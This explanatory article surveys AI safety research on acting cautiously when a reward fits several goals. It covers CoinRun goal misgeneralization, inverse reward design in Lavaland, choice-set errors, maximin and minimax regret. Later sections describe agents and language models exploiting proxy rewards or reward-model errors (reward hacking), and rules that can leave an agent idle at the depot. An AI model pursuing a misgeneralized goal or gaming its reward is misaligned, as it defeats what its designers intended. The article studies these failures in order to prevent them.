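# Conservative behavior under ambiguous rewards: acting cautiously until the ambiguity is resolved

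## What is an ambiguous reward, and what does a conservative agent do with it?

Engineers train many AI systems by scoring their behavior, and the scores often fit more than one possible goal. These goals agree about every situation the system has met so far but disagree about one it meets later. Conservative behavior under ambiguous rewards is a proposal from AI safety research for such cases. Under this proposal, the system does only what all of these goals rate as acceptable until a person or further evidence settles which goal its designers intended.

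Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical score. At each moment the agent is in some situation, or *state*. It takes an action, and the world moves to a new state, perhaps partly by chance. A *reward function* assigns a number to each situation or course of action, and the agent tries to make that number large. A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the action it takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards usually counting for a little less than earlier ones. Training searches for a policy of high value.

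Given a reward function and a model of the world, one can in principle work out the best policy, but recovering the reward function from behavior is much harder. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) give a small example in which an expert keeps returning to one state. From there, chance sends it back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two other states with probability 0.3. The expert may value the state it returns to, but it could just as well value either of the other two and return because that is how to reach them. Observing more of the same behavior would not show which state it values.

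Each of these explanations is a *candidate reward*, a reward function that fits everything the agent saw in training and may be the intended one. A reward is ambiguous when more than one candidate is left. An agent that receives its rewards directly instead of watching an expert has the same problem, because it receives them only in the situations that came up in training, and any function that gives the same rewards in those situations is also a candidate.

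### How a concept splits

Candidate rewards usually agree in training because certain features always occurred together there. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the stopping of the heart. This definition was easy to measure and adequate, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain accompanied a stopped heart. The medical history *Defining Death Anew* explains that the brain dies without the blood that the heart and lungs supply, and the heart and lungs fail without stimulation from the brain.

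In the 1960s, hospital technology made it possible for the heart and the brain to stop at different times. According to *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination*, mechanical ventilators kept some patients' hearts beating after their brains had stopped, while heart-lung bypass kept blood flowing to the brain when surgeons stopped the heart. In Franklin and colleagues' example, a police AI that still defined death as the heart stopping would now arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing deaths.

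People took a while to repair the concept of death. The clinical overview *Brain death* dates the first description of a neurological death to 1959, the first clinical criteria, from a group at Harvard, to 1968, and the legal basis in the United States to 1980. The American statute, which *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* quotes, counts a person as dead after the irreversible loss either of circulation and breathing or of all brain function. The lawmakers accepted both criteria and added the word "irreversible" so that the transplant patient would not count as dead. Someone listing candidate definitions in 1950 might well have left this one out.

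A *concept split* happens when features that always occurred together in training stop doing so, and one concept becomes several. Franklin and colleagues use *model splintering* for the wider case, in which conditions change so much that the definitions and concepts a system uses to describe the world stop being valid. *Value splintering* is the effect of this on a goal. The reward function relied on one of those concepts, and there are now several ways to extend it. All of them match the old data, but some reward quite different things in the new conditions. They expect splintering nearly everywhere, because they think every concept outside mathematics stands for a bundle of correlated features, and those correlations can fail.

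A split can produce far more candidates than a person would notice. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of that paper, gives an example in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Each picture in a set shows either a zero above another zero, labeled "zero", or a one above another one, labeled "one". A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the pixels contain hundreds. The upper left curve of one zero, for example, would be enough to determine the label. Which features are worth telling apart depends on what the system sees next. The useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit" if it starts to see zeros above ones, but they are different if it sees digits whose left and right halves do not match. An agent therefore cannot finish its list of candidates before it leaves training, and the quality of that list limits every method for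 acting cautiously across it.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard experimental case is CoinRun, a simple platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where it started at the left and dodged enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin, which in every training level was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end with as much skill as before.

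The reward function was correct and rewarded only the coin. But "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" gave the same result on every training level, so both were candidates, and the agent's policy followed the wrong one. The training lacked a *distinguishing situation*, one in which the intended reward and a rival candidate call for different behavior. Langosco and colleagues got a large improvement by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent could follow the coin anywhere in a level after training with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level. The experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also depend on levels with distinguishing situations, and there too the agents that failed seem to have kept enough skill to pursue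 the rival goal.

The remedy works when someone has thought of the split beforehand. It is less clear what to do when nobody has, or when even a person could not say which candidate is right. Langosco and colleagues also give an example of this. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked its path. This was a mistake if the designers cared about shape, but not if they cared about color. Nothing in training indicated which reading was right, and the agent acted on one without taking the other into account.

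A *conservative agent* would instead treat both readings as possible and prefer actions that are acceptable under all, or nearly all, of its candidate rewards.

### A robot that must keep to the paths

An invented example makes the choice concrete. A company tells its delivery robot to keep to "paths" and trains it only on roads. Every surface that the robot could drive on in training was also one that it had permission to use. On its first real route it comes to a private track, which is shorter than the road, and a garden, which is shorter still. The concept "path" now splits into two candidates:

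- R1: a path is any surface that the robot can drive on.
- R2: a path is any surface that the robot has permission to use.

Under R1, the shortcuts are simply good. Under R2, taking the track is a minor trespass that cancels most of the shortcut's benefit, and cutting through the garden is a serious harm. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.9 to R1 and 0.1 to R2.

| Action | Reward under R1 | Reward under R2 | Expected value | Worst case |
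|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Private track | 10 | 1 | 9.1 | 1 |
| Garden | 14 | −20 | 10.6 | −20 |

An agent that maximizes expected value weights each reward by the probability of its candidate and adds the results. For the garden, the total is 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × (−20) = 12.6 − 2 = 10.6, compared with 9.1 for the track and 4 for the road, so the robot drives through the garden.

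*Maximin* means choosing the action whose worst result across the candidates is best. The worst result is −20 for the garden, 1 for the track, 0 for waiting and 4 for the road, so the robot takes the road. Even while being cautious, it delivers parcels, using the only route that scores the same under both candidates.

Maximin ignores the probabilities, so the robot would take the road even if R2 had only a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, which many people will find excessive. Other rules fall between the two. Minimax regret, for instance, compares each action with the best one available under the same candidate, and CVaR (conditional value at risk) averages over the worst cases, up to a chosen fraction of all cases.

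There is also some reason to doubt the probabilities. They are the robot's *posterior*, the probabilities it gives to its hypotheses after taking the evidence into account. But R1 and R2 fit the training on roads equally well, so by Bayes' rule training cannot have shifted the odds between them. The nine-to-one ratio is whatever the robot started with, perhaps because of a general preference for simple rules. Such a preference is weak support for R1 over R2. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on agents that must infer a reward from behavior alone, where a bias toward simple explanations is not enough, in general, to find the true reward.

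### Why averaging does not produce caution

An agent that maximizes expected value will not act cautiously simply because it is unsure of its goal.

The expected-value column of the table can itself be treated as a reward function, with 0 for waiting, 4 for the road, 9.1 for the track and 10.6 for the garden. A robot certain of this reward function would drive through the garden, and so does the robot that is unsure between R1 and R2. The second robot's knowledge that it is unsure therefore has no effect on what it does.

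The same holds for long courses of action, and the proof by Ramachandran and Amir is short. Fix a policy and work out how often, on average, it brings the agent into each state, counting later visits for less. Call this list of numbers *w*, and let *R* be the list of rewards for the states. The value of the policy is the sum of visits times rewards, *w* · *R*. Since *w* depends on the policy and on how the world works, but not on the reward, averaging over the uncertain reward leaves it alone:

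E[*w* · *R*] = *w* · E[*R*]

The policy with the best average value over the possible rewards is the best policy for the mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir proved this for worlds with finitely many states, and Schwarzer and colleagues extended it to infinite ones, provided that rewards are bounded and some technical conditions hold. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward that a designer wrote down as evidence about the intended one. An agent that planned with the average reward would ignore the remaining uncertainty, so they had it plan for the worst case instead.

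Averaging does count possible harm, in proportion to its size and probability. If R2 had a probability above 0.16, the track would have a higher average than the garden, and above two thirds the road would have the highest. But the average ignores spread, so it treats a sure 10.6 the same as a gamble between 14 and −20 at these odds. A defender of expected value will say that the gamble is worth taking if the numbers are right, and that anyone who dislikes it should put a larger harm in the table. That is a fair reply when the numbers are good, but the robot more or less made these up. Had it put the harm to the garden at 40 instead of 20, the track would have come out ahead, and nothing in its training bears on which figure is closer. Most of the case for a cautious rule rests on how easily such guesses can change the choice.

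Averaging can also work well. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) gave an algorithm called ACE levels with the coin in new places, without any rewards, and it produced two candidates, in effect "go right" and "get the coin". An agent that maximized the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent and 55.50% for a crude policy of always moving right, which bumped into coins along the way. When a person looked at one image for each candidate and picked the coin, the figure rose to 71.70%. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check how it arrived at just the two candidates that mattered. The average helped because an agent in CoinRun can both get the coin and go right, and neither candidate penalizes what the other rewards. For the delivery robot, R2 penalizes as damage what R1 rates highest,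 so maximizing the average amounts to betting on R1.

Caution therefore has to come from the rule for choosing actions or from a chance to learn more before acting. The proof above leaves out the second, since its agent gets no new evidence about the reward. On every trip, taking the road gives up 5.1 points of expected value compared with the track, and 10 points compared with the garden if the designers meant R1. The table doesn't show how much reward the same caution would give up on tasks harder than delivering parcels. The road also gives a reward of 4 under both candidates, so a robot that keeps to it learns nothing about what "paths" meant, however many trips it makes. Unless it gets that information some other way, its caution may never end.

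## How does a robot avoid a danger its designer forgot?

In the delivery example, a person listed the two candidates and assigned numbers to them. A robot at work would have to produce its own, including candidates about things nobody had in mind. Inverse reward design, a method from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats a written reward as evidence. It builds the candidates from that reward and a description of the environment it was written for, both of which a robot's makers can usually supply.

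In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly and to stay off the grass where it can. She expects only dirt paths and lawns, so her reward covers only those. Rob then works in a place with lava, which her reward does not penalize, and the shortest route goes through it.

The reward Alice wrote, called the *proxy reward*, was fine for the world she had in mind. But a reward that also penalized lava would have led to the same behavior there, since that world had no lava. Rob should therefore treat both as candidates for what Alice wants, regardless of which one she wrote.

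### How likely was Alice to write this reward?

The method assumes that a route's reward is a weighted sum of its feature counts, such as the number of dirt cells and grass cells it crosses. Let θ be the weights of the intended reward, which Rob does not know. For any proxy, let *f*(proxy) be the average feature counts of the routes a robot would take in the training world if it planned with that proxy. The true reward Alice can expect from a proxy is then θ · *f*(proxy).

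Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behavior, as judged by the true reward, in the training world:

P(proxy | θ, training world) ∝ exp(β × θ · *f*(proxy))

The number β describes how good a designer Alice is. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and as β grows she almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule turns the model around and gives the posterior for the intended weights:

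P(θ | proxy, training world) ∝ P(θ) × exp(β × θ · *f*(proxy)) / *Z*(θ)

Here P(θ) is the prior, the probabilities Rob starts with. *Z*(θ) is the normalizing constant, the sum of exp(β × θ · *f*(*q*)) over every proxy *q* that Alice could have written. Dividing by it makes the probabilities of her options add up to one.

In a small invented example, Alice's training map has two routes to the target, one over six cells of dirt and one over four cells of grass. Every candidate gives a penalty of 1 for each dirt cell. The candidates differ on grass, where the penalty is either 1 or 3 per cell, and on lava, where it is either 0 or 10. Suppose β is 1 and Alice could write either of two proxies, one for each route. She writes the one that sends the robot over dirt.

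| Candidate | Dirt route | Grass route | Probability that Alice writes the dirt proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −1, lava 0 | −6 | −4 | 0.12 |
| Grass −1, lava −10 | −6 | −4 | 0.12 |
| Grass −3, lava 0 | −6 | −12 | 0.998 |
| Grass −3, lava −10 | −6 | −12 | 0.998 |

If Rob starts with equal odds on all four candidates, it ends with a probability of about 0.89 that grass carries a penalty of 3. Rob has learned something about grass from the designer, even though the designer's robot never stepped on any.

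The robot has learned nothing about lava, because neither route crosses any. The lava count is zero whichever proxy Alice writes, so the formula always multiplies the lava weight by zero, and the odds between "lava 0" and "lava −10" stay at one to one. In general, if no route in the training world touches lava, the likelihood doesn't depend on the lava weight, which keeps its prior distribution. The lava weight in Alice's own proxy makes no difference, even if she set it to zero.

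Grass and lava are both missing from the route that Alice's proxy produced, but Rob treats them differently. The term exp(β × θ · *f*(proxy)) is the same for all four candidates, since the dirt route scores −6 under each. All the evidence about grass therefore comes from *Z*(θ), which includes the grass route that Alice could have chosen but didn't. Lava was never among her options, so Rob gets no evidence about it from *Z*(θ). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand each other. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, because the speaker could just as easily have said "all".

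The same calculation applies to the split concepts in the previous section. If two sensors always agreed about which cells were targets, their readings had the same counts on every training route, so the likelihood depends only on the sum of their weights. Rob can then estimate how much a target is worth, but not how to divide that value between the sensors.

### Computing the posterior

In the invented case, *Z*(θ) has two terms. In a real one, Alice could have written any of infinitely many proxies, and computing each term requires solving a planning problem to find the feature counts of the routes a robot would take under that proxy. Rob would have to repeat all this for every θ it considers. Statisticians call such a model doubly intractable.

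Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two ways around this. One was to draw a limited number of proxies at random, solve the planning problem for each, and sum only those terms. They found that including the candidate θ itself in the list helped.

The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over routes. It uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations by assuming that the probability of a person taking a route grows exponentially with the route's reward. Rob solves the training world with Alice's proxy, computes the average feature counts, and treats them as if Alice had demonstrated β routes with those counts. Rob uses a larger β the more it trusts Alice as a designer. *Inverse Reward Design* argues that little is lost by turning the proxy into behavior, because a proxy only indicates which behavior is good in the training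 world. The reward for lava drops out of this calculation too, since no route in the training world contains any lava.

### Planning for the worst sampled reward

Rob now has a posterior in which the lava weight could be almost anything the prior allows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of weights from this posterior and have Rob choose the route whose worst score across the samples is highest, a rule called maximin. If any sample gives lava a negative weight, a route through lava scores badly. Averaging the samples instead would not keep Rob off the lava, because a prior spread evenly around zero gives lava an average weight of zero.

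Rob can take the worst case over a whole route or over each step separately. Suppose a route crosses one cell of ice and one of sand, both new to Rob, and there are two samples. In one, the ice is worth −5 and the sand +4. In the other, the ice is worth +4 and the sand −5. The whole route scores −1 under either sample, so its worst case is −1. Step by step, the worst case is −5 for each cell, which adds up to −10. The per-step rule is more conservative because it can use a different sample for each cell, so its total can be lower than under any single sample.

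The per-step rule proved substantially more robust in their tests despite this apparent defect. They suspect that sampling explains the difference. The per-route rule fully protects Rob only if a single sample contains the worst case for every kind of cell, whereas the per-step rule only needs each kind of cell to look bad in some sample. If three unfamiliar terrains each look bad in a tenth of the samples, independently, all three look bad together in only one sample in a thousand. A set of 100 samples will usually contain no such sample, but it will almost certainly contain at least one bad rating for each terrain.

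The per-step rule is also easier to compute. Giving each cell its worst rating produces an ordinary reward function, which any standard planner can use. The worst case over whole routes can't be calculated cell by cell, so it needs a special method.

Other cautious planners may do better. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) compared the per-step worst case with a rule that takes a cell's average reward and subtracts a penalty based on the variance of its sampled rewards. On 12 × 12 grids, the variance rule with a light penalty lost less reward than the worst-case rule and produced more predictable results. But Liampas notes that a heavy enough penalty can make a robot choose an action known to be harmful over a good one whose reward is uncertain, because variance measures only how much the sampled rewards differ. Under the worst-case rule, the robot would choose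 the harmful action only if the other might be even worse.

### What counts as zero

Adding a constant, such as 100, to every score under one candidate reward function doesn't change how a robot that maximizes average reward ranks its actions, because every action's average rises by the same amount. It can change the ranking if the robot plans for the worst case.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the problem with two actions. If the features are shifted so that the second action's are all zero, that action scores zero under every candidate reward function. The first action then has a negative worst case unless every candidate scores it higher, so the robot picks the second. But the shift was arbitrary. If the first action's features had been set to zero instead, the robot would have picked the first, again unless every candidate scored the other higher. They also prove that shifting the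 features of the training world leaves the posterior unchanged, so the problem comes entirely from the planner.

The delivery robot has the same problem. In its table, waiting scored 0 under both candidates, and maximin chose the road. Suppose instead that driving through the garden scores 0, and every other action is scored by how much better or worse it is than that.

| Action | Under R1 | Under R2 | Worst case |
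|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −14 | 20 | −14 |
| Road | −10 | 24 | −10 |
| Private track | −4 | 21 | −4 |
| Garden | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gaps between the actions within each column have not changed, so a robot certain of R1 or certain of R2 would act as before. But a robot using maximin now goes through the garden. "Choose the safest action" has no meaning until someone specifies the *reference point*, which is what the actions are compared with.

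Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

- The starting state counts as zero. When the candidates disagree strongly about everything else, the robot stays where it is, or tries to.
- The average feature counts from the training world count as zero. The robot then falls back on doing what it would have done in training.
- Each candidate has its own zero, the logarithm of a sum over all routes of the exponential of their reward. This measures how much reward that candidate makes available overall, so a route does well if it compares well with the other routes under every candidate.

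The training average did best. The researchers attributed this to the similarity of their training and test worlds. Although the test added a new kind of cell, Rob could usually still find a route much like one from training. They expected the right choice to vary with the situation. Where nothing resembles the training world, there may be no route with familiar feature counts, and stopping at the start may be the better default, though stopping would be a poor default for a robot already halfway across a road.

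### The experiments in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran their experiment in a grid world they called Lavaland. Rob moves one cell at a time in the four compass directions, over dirt, grass, lava or a target. The true reward favors reaching the target quickly, keeping off the grass and avoiding lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers measured the fraction of runs in which Rob touched lava and compared it with the fraction for a robot that took the proxy literally.

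In two versions, Rob's features indicated the terrain type directly. The first was Alice's case, where the feature for lava was always zero in training. In the second, Rob had two sets of sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test one set registered lava as grass and the other registered it as a target. The literal robot might head for lava cells if they were closer than the real target. A robot that used inverse reward design went to the target on which both sets agreed. The method reliably avoided lava in both versions.

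A feature that names the forgotten danger is a generous gift, though. Alice would hardly have built a lava detector and then forgotten about lava. The two harder versions took it away. Each kind of terrain now produced a cloud of 50-dimensional readings, and nothing in them was labeled as lava. Alice wanted the target to be worth +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2, and she could pass this on in either of two ways:

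- She could fit a linear reward to 1,000 readings of grass, dirt and targets. The results were then about as good as in the easy versions. Many different weightings of the 50 numbers fit the three known terrains, and some of them rate lava as terrible, so the worst-case planner kept away from it.
- She could train a classifier to sort cells into dirt, grass and target, and attach her reward to its output. Every method did much worse, the literal robot included.

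The results were poor because the classifier had to label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target before the cell was scored. With several lava cells on a map, there was a fair chance that it would label at least one of them a target. Inverse reward design lost most of its advantage because it reasoned about terrain that the classifier had already labeled, and a robot can't be unsure about a difference that its features don't preserve.

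The experiment did not test whether human designers make mistakes in the way the model assumes. Alice was a program, and the researchers drew the proxy at random in the easy versions and fixed it themselves in the hard ones. They also chose the planner's per-step rule and training-average reference point by comparing the options on the two easy versions before the main experiment. That probably made the results on those versions look a little better, but not the results on the two hard ones.

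### What the prior has to contain

Rob avoids lava only if its prior gives some probability to weights that make lava bad. In the invented case above, the worst candidate weights give a lava cell a penalty of 10. If a lava cell would destroy the robot, that penalty is far too small, because Rob would still cross one to avoid a detour of eleven dirt cells. Worst-case planning considers only the weights in the prior, so someone has to include weights that make the danger bad enough.

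A linear reward can also leave the true reward out of the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain encoded by its color, as amounts of red, green and blue. No weighted sum of these three values is likely to match what Alice wants, and when the true reward is not among the candidates, the posterior can be narrow and still wrong. They also assumed that designers' errors are random, although real designers probably overlook the same things repeatedly. Their planner would avoid a strange pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava, which is one reason they expected the posterior to be most useful for choosing questions to ask the designer.

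### What the robot assumes Alice could have done

Rob's caution about lava also depends on lava never having been among Alice's options. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up that adds questions for the designer, restates the problem as one where the robot knows both the proxy Alice chose and the set of proxies she was choosing from. The robot also has to know which world she had in mind.

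Suppose Rob wrongly believes that Alice's training map contained a two-cell shortcut through lava. It also knows that her proxy gives lava a weight of zero. On that map, a robot with her proxy would have taken the shortcut, so Rob mistakes her oversight for evidence that she doesn't mind lava. With the numbers used earlier, and a third proxy for the third route, its odds that lava is harmless rise from even to more than a million to one.

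Rob would make the opposite mistake if he assumed that Alice could have written only the proxy she did write. *Z*(θ) would then have a single term, which would cancel the numerator, and every candidate would explain her choice equally well. Rob would learn nothing from the proxy, not even that Alice dislikes grass, and a worst-case planner would treat all terrain as it treats lava.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, proved a general version of this for robots that learn from demonstrations. They call the demonstrations a person is able to give the *choice set*. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee without tilting it, but isn't skilled enough and spills some. If the robot assumes the person could have made any movement, it concludes that the person wanted to spill, because other movements would have spilled less.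 If the robot assumes the person could have made only movements like this one or clumsier ones, it concludes that the person may well have wanted to spill nothing, because the alternatives would have spilled more.

They call a robot risk-averse if it ends up less certain about the reward than a robot that knew the person's true options, and risk-seeking if it ends up more certain. They prove that a robot that overestimates the person's options is risk-seeking, and in the worst case becomes sure of the wrong reward. A robot that underestimates them is risk-averse, and in the worst case learns nothing. So how cautious the inference is depends on what the robot assumes about the person's options, even before it applies any rule for choosing actions.

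A robot can't rely on demonstrations to reveal everything a person could do, because people try to show good behavior. If a fairly careful teacher (β = 5) can either tilt a cup or tip it right over, the chance of seeing it tip over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey instead had the robot generate alternatives by adding small errors to each demonstration and simplifying the joystick movements. Ten students then taught a seven-jointed arm three tasks that were hard to do properly with the joystick. The robot that compared their attempts with these alternatives came closer to the intended reward than one that assumed the students could have made any movement.

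Earlier experiments suggest the opposite about confidence. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, simulated people and robots in four grid worlds with lava. When the person's best option was in both their actual choice set and the one the robot assumed, a robot that assumed too few options tended to be overconfident, and one that assumed too many tended to be underconfident. They advise assuming a large choice set, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey advise a small one.

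Part of the difference probably comes from the mathematical assumptions about the person. Jonnavittula and Losey's proof assumes a perfectly rational person, so each demonstration either fits a candidate or rules it out, and adding options can only rule out more candidates. Freedman and colleagues' robot allowed for a noisy person, so each added option shifts the candidates' probabilities by degrees and can bring them closer together. But noise cannot be the whole explanation, because Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations included noisy people and agreed with their proof.

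They agree more about the serious errors. Freedman and colleagues found by far the largest losses when the two choice sets only partly overlapped and the best option was on the robot's list but not the person's. The robot then lost an average of 2.06 in reward compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, against 0.23 when its list contained all of the person's options and a better one. When the sets only partly overlap, a person may choose what looks to the robot like the worst thing on the list, and the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. The coffee spiller is in this position, as is Alice on the imaginary map with the lava shortcut. To avoid a danger its designer forgot, then, a robot should not assume she had an option that was never available to her.

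### Scaling the method up

After Lavaland in 2017, the inference was the first part of the method to be tested with real robots and real designers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) used the same designer model, with the sampled normalizing constant, to combine proxy rewards that people had written separately for each environment. Participants designed rewards for grid worlds and for a seven-jointed arm moving among fragile objects and a person. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments together, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. The robots planned with the average of the posterior, however, so the study supports the inference but did not test cautious planning.

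He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, applied the model to a simplified self-driving car that has to merge into the leftmost lane. They used the posterior to find environments in which the current proxy was likely to fail and showed these to the designer before deployment. This can reveal a danger the designer forgot, if the simulator can generate it. He and Dragan warn that a car may still fail in unexpected ways if the world it drives in differs drastically from the development environments.

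The full method, which combines inference with cautious planning, has been harder to scale up. In a comment on Armstrong's *Immobile AI makes a move* (2021), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that at least one project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had tried to do so, and that it "proved challenging to get working". Liampas's 2023 study combines the two parts but still uses a small grid.

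Recent work on neural networks mostly keeps the pessimism and drops the model of the designer. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy, an existing way of behaving that people already accept. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of *r* in the situations that this policy visits. Every reward function with that correlation is a candidate, and they train the agent against the worst of them. With the proxy rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the agent ends up maximizing

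*r* × (average proxy reward) − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − (average proxy reward)²)

where χ² measures how far the agent's pattern of visits departs from that of the reference policy. If *r* is 1, the penalty disappears and the agent simply trusts the proxy. If *r* is close to 0, almost all that matters is staying near familiar behavior.

The lava problem takes another form here. The correlation places no limit on the reward in places the reference policy never goes, so the worst candidate reward function can be arbitrarily bad there. Liu and colleagues' guarantee of improvement over the reference policy covers only agents that stay out of those places.

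They tested the approach in five simulated tasks, including traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring and the training of a language model. It did better in the worst case than an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference policy, and it stayed competitive on the true reward. But these scores exclude any run that entered territory the reference policy never visits, so they are weak evidence that the agent would avoid lava. They reported separately how often such runs occurred. The agent also relies on a neural network to recognize unvisited territory. In the pandemic and glucose tasks the network found none, and they suspect that it may have missed rare cases. Nobody has a principled way to set *r* either. They tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

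Such a broad set of candidate rewards can make an agent too cautious, so they also tried a version that allows only weighted sums of known features, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had done. This version lost much of its advantage when they scored it using features missing from its training. Nine years later, even with much larger models, the candidates still have to include something close to the true reward.

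*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the proxy reward differently. An agent trains on it, people compare the agent's behavior with a reference policy's, and the method lowers the reward only for steps where the proxy was too high. This needs no prior over lava, but someone has to see the agent go wrong first, which is acceptable in a simulator.

In language models, the candidates are usually several reward models, each trained to predict which answers people prefer. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), earlier experiments found that a language model exploits their errors less when they are combined pessimistically. Liu and colleagues got only limited improvement in true reward from such an ensemble in their language-model task. *A Unifying Lens* derives a single formula for the combined reward, whose pessimistic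 form is −τ × log E[exp(−*R*/τ)], where *R* is the uncertain reward and τ sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. A large τ gives something close to the average, and a small one approaches the worst case. For the delivery robot's garden, where the average is 10.6 and the worst case is −20, the formula gives about 0.4 at τ = 10.

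## Which rule should choose between candidate rewards?

Maximin sends the delivery robot along the road, and maximizing the average sends it through the garden. Neither rule picks the private track, although it scores close to the best route under either reward. The track scores 4 points less than the garden if the designers meant R1 (any surface the robot can drive on), and 3 points less than the road if they meant R2 (any surface it has permission to use). A rule based on these gaps can select a different route from one based only on the scores.

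### Minimax regret

An action's *regret* under a candidate reward is the best score available under that candidate minus the action's own score. The best score is 14 under R1, for the garden, and 4 under R2, for the road.

| Action | Regret under R1 | Regret under R2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 14 | 4 | 14 |
| Road | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Private track | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Garden | 0 | 24 | 24 |

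*Minimax regret* means choosing the action whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the track. The robot doesn't need probabilities for this. It doesn't need a reference point either, because adding 100 to every score under one candidate also raises the best score by 100, so the regrets don't change.

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested the minimax regret rule without endorsing it. The 2009 paper *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applied it to agents that plan many steps ahead and know only a range for each reward. It treats the choice as a game in which the agent picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent then picks the reward function within the ranges that makes the agent's regret largest. If the largest regret the opponent can force is δ, no other policy would beat the agent's by more than δ, whichever candidate is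 right. Choosing the policy with the best average across the candidates doesn't guarantee such a limit.

Minimax regret is harder to compute than maximin, which a planner can work out one step at a time. The imagined opponent who picks the reward function must keep to one choice over the whole course of action, because switching partway through would overstate the regret. Regan and Boutilier start with a few reward functions, find the policy with the lowest maximum regret on those, add the reward function that gives this policy the most regret, and repeat until no addition raises the maximum. They could solve only small problems exactly, though a faster approximation had errors well under 10% on average.

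In one test, an agent using minimax regret could ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reward for some action is at least 5. In random problems with ten states and five actions, the agent needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a policy with no regret left. Policies chosen by minimax regret also lost much less of the true reward than maximin policies did. Some of this advantage came from better questions. The agent used the regret calculation to identify the few rewards that mattered and didn't ask about most of the others, so 67.8% of the original uncertainty remained. However, the simulated users always answered correctly, and the true reward was always within the ranges.

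### The most hostile candidate

Maximin judges each action only by its lowest score under any candidate reward. Suppose the robot's list has a third candidate, under which the parcels are worthless, any trip scores −50 and waiting scores −49. Waiting now has the highest worst-case score, so the robot stays at the depot to avoid losing one point. Minimax regret still picks the track, because under the third candidate every trip is only one point worse than waiting. Regan and Boutilier prefer regret because it counts a bad score against a policy only if another policy would have done better under the same reward.

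But a hostile candidate also causes problems for the regret rule. If the third candidate gives −100 for every trip and 0 for waiting, each trip has a regret of 100, while the largest regret for waiting is 14. Both rules then keep the robot at the depot, however unlikely this candidate is. So it matters a great deal who decides which candidates belong on the list.

An early application of maximin to rewards shows how much. In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treated learning from an expert as a game. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the weights are unknown, but none is negative and they add up to one. The learner picks a policy, an opponent picks the weights, and the learner tries to make this difference as large as possible:

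(learner's reward) − (expert's reward)

The learner can always do at least as well as the expert, whatever the weights are. For any fixed weights, some policy does as well as the expert. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the learner does just as well if it has to choose before it sees the weights, provided it can choose its policy at random. The algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then shifts weight toward the features on which that policy did worst compared with the expert, and repeats. At the end it picks at random among the policies it has found. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

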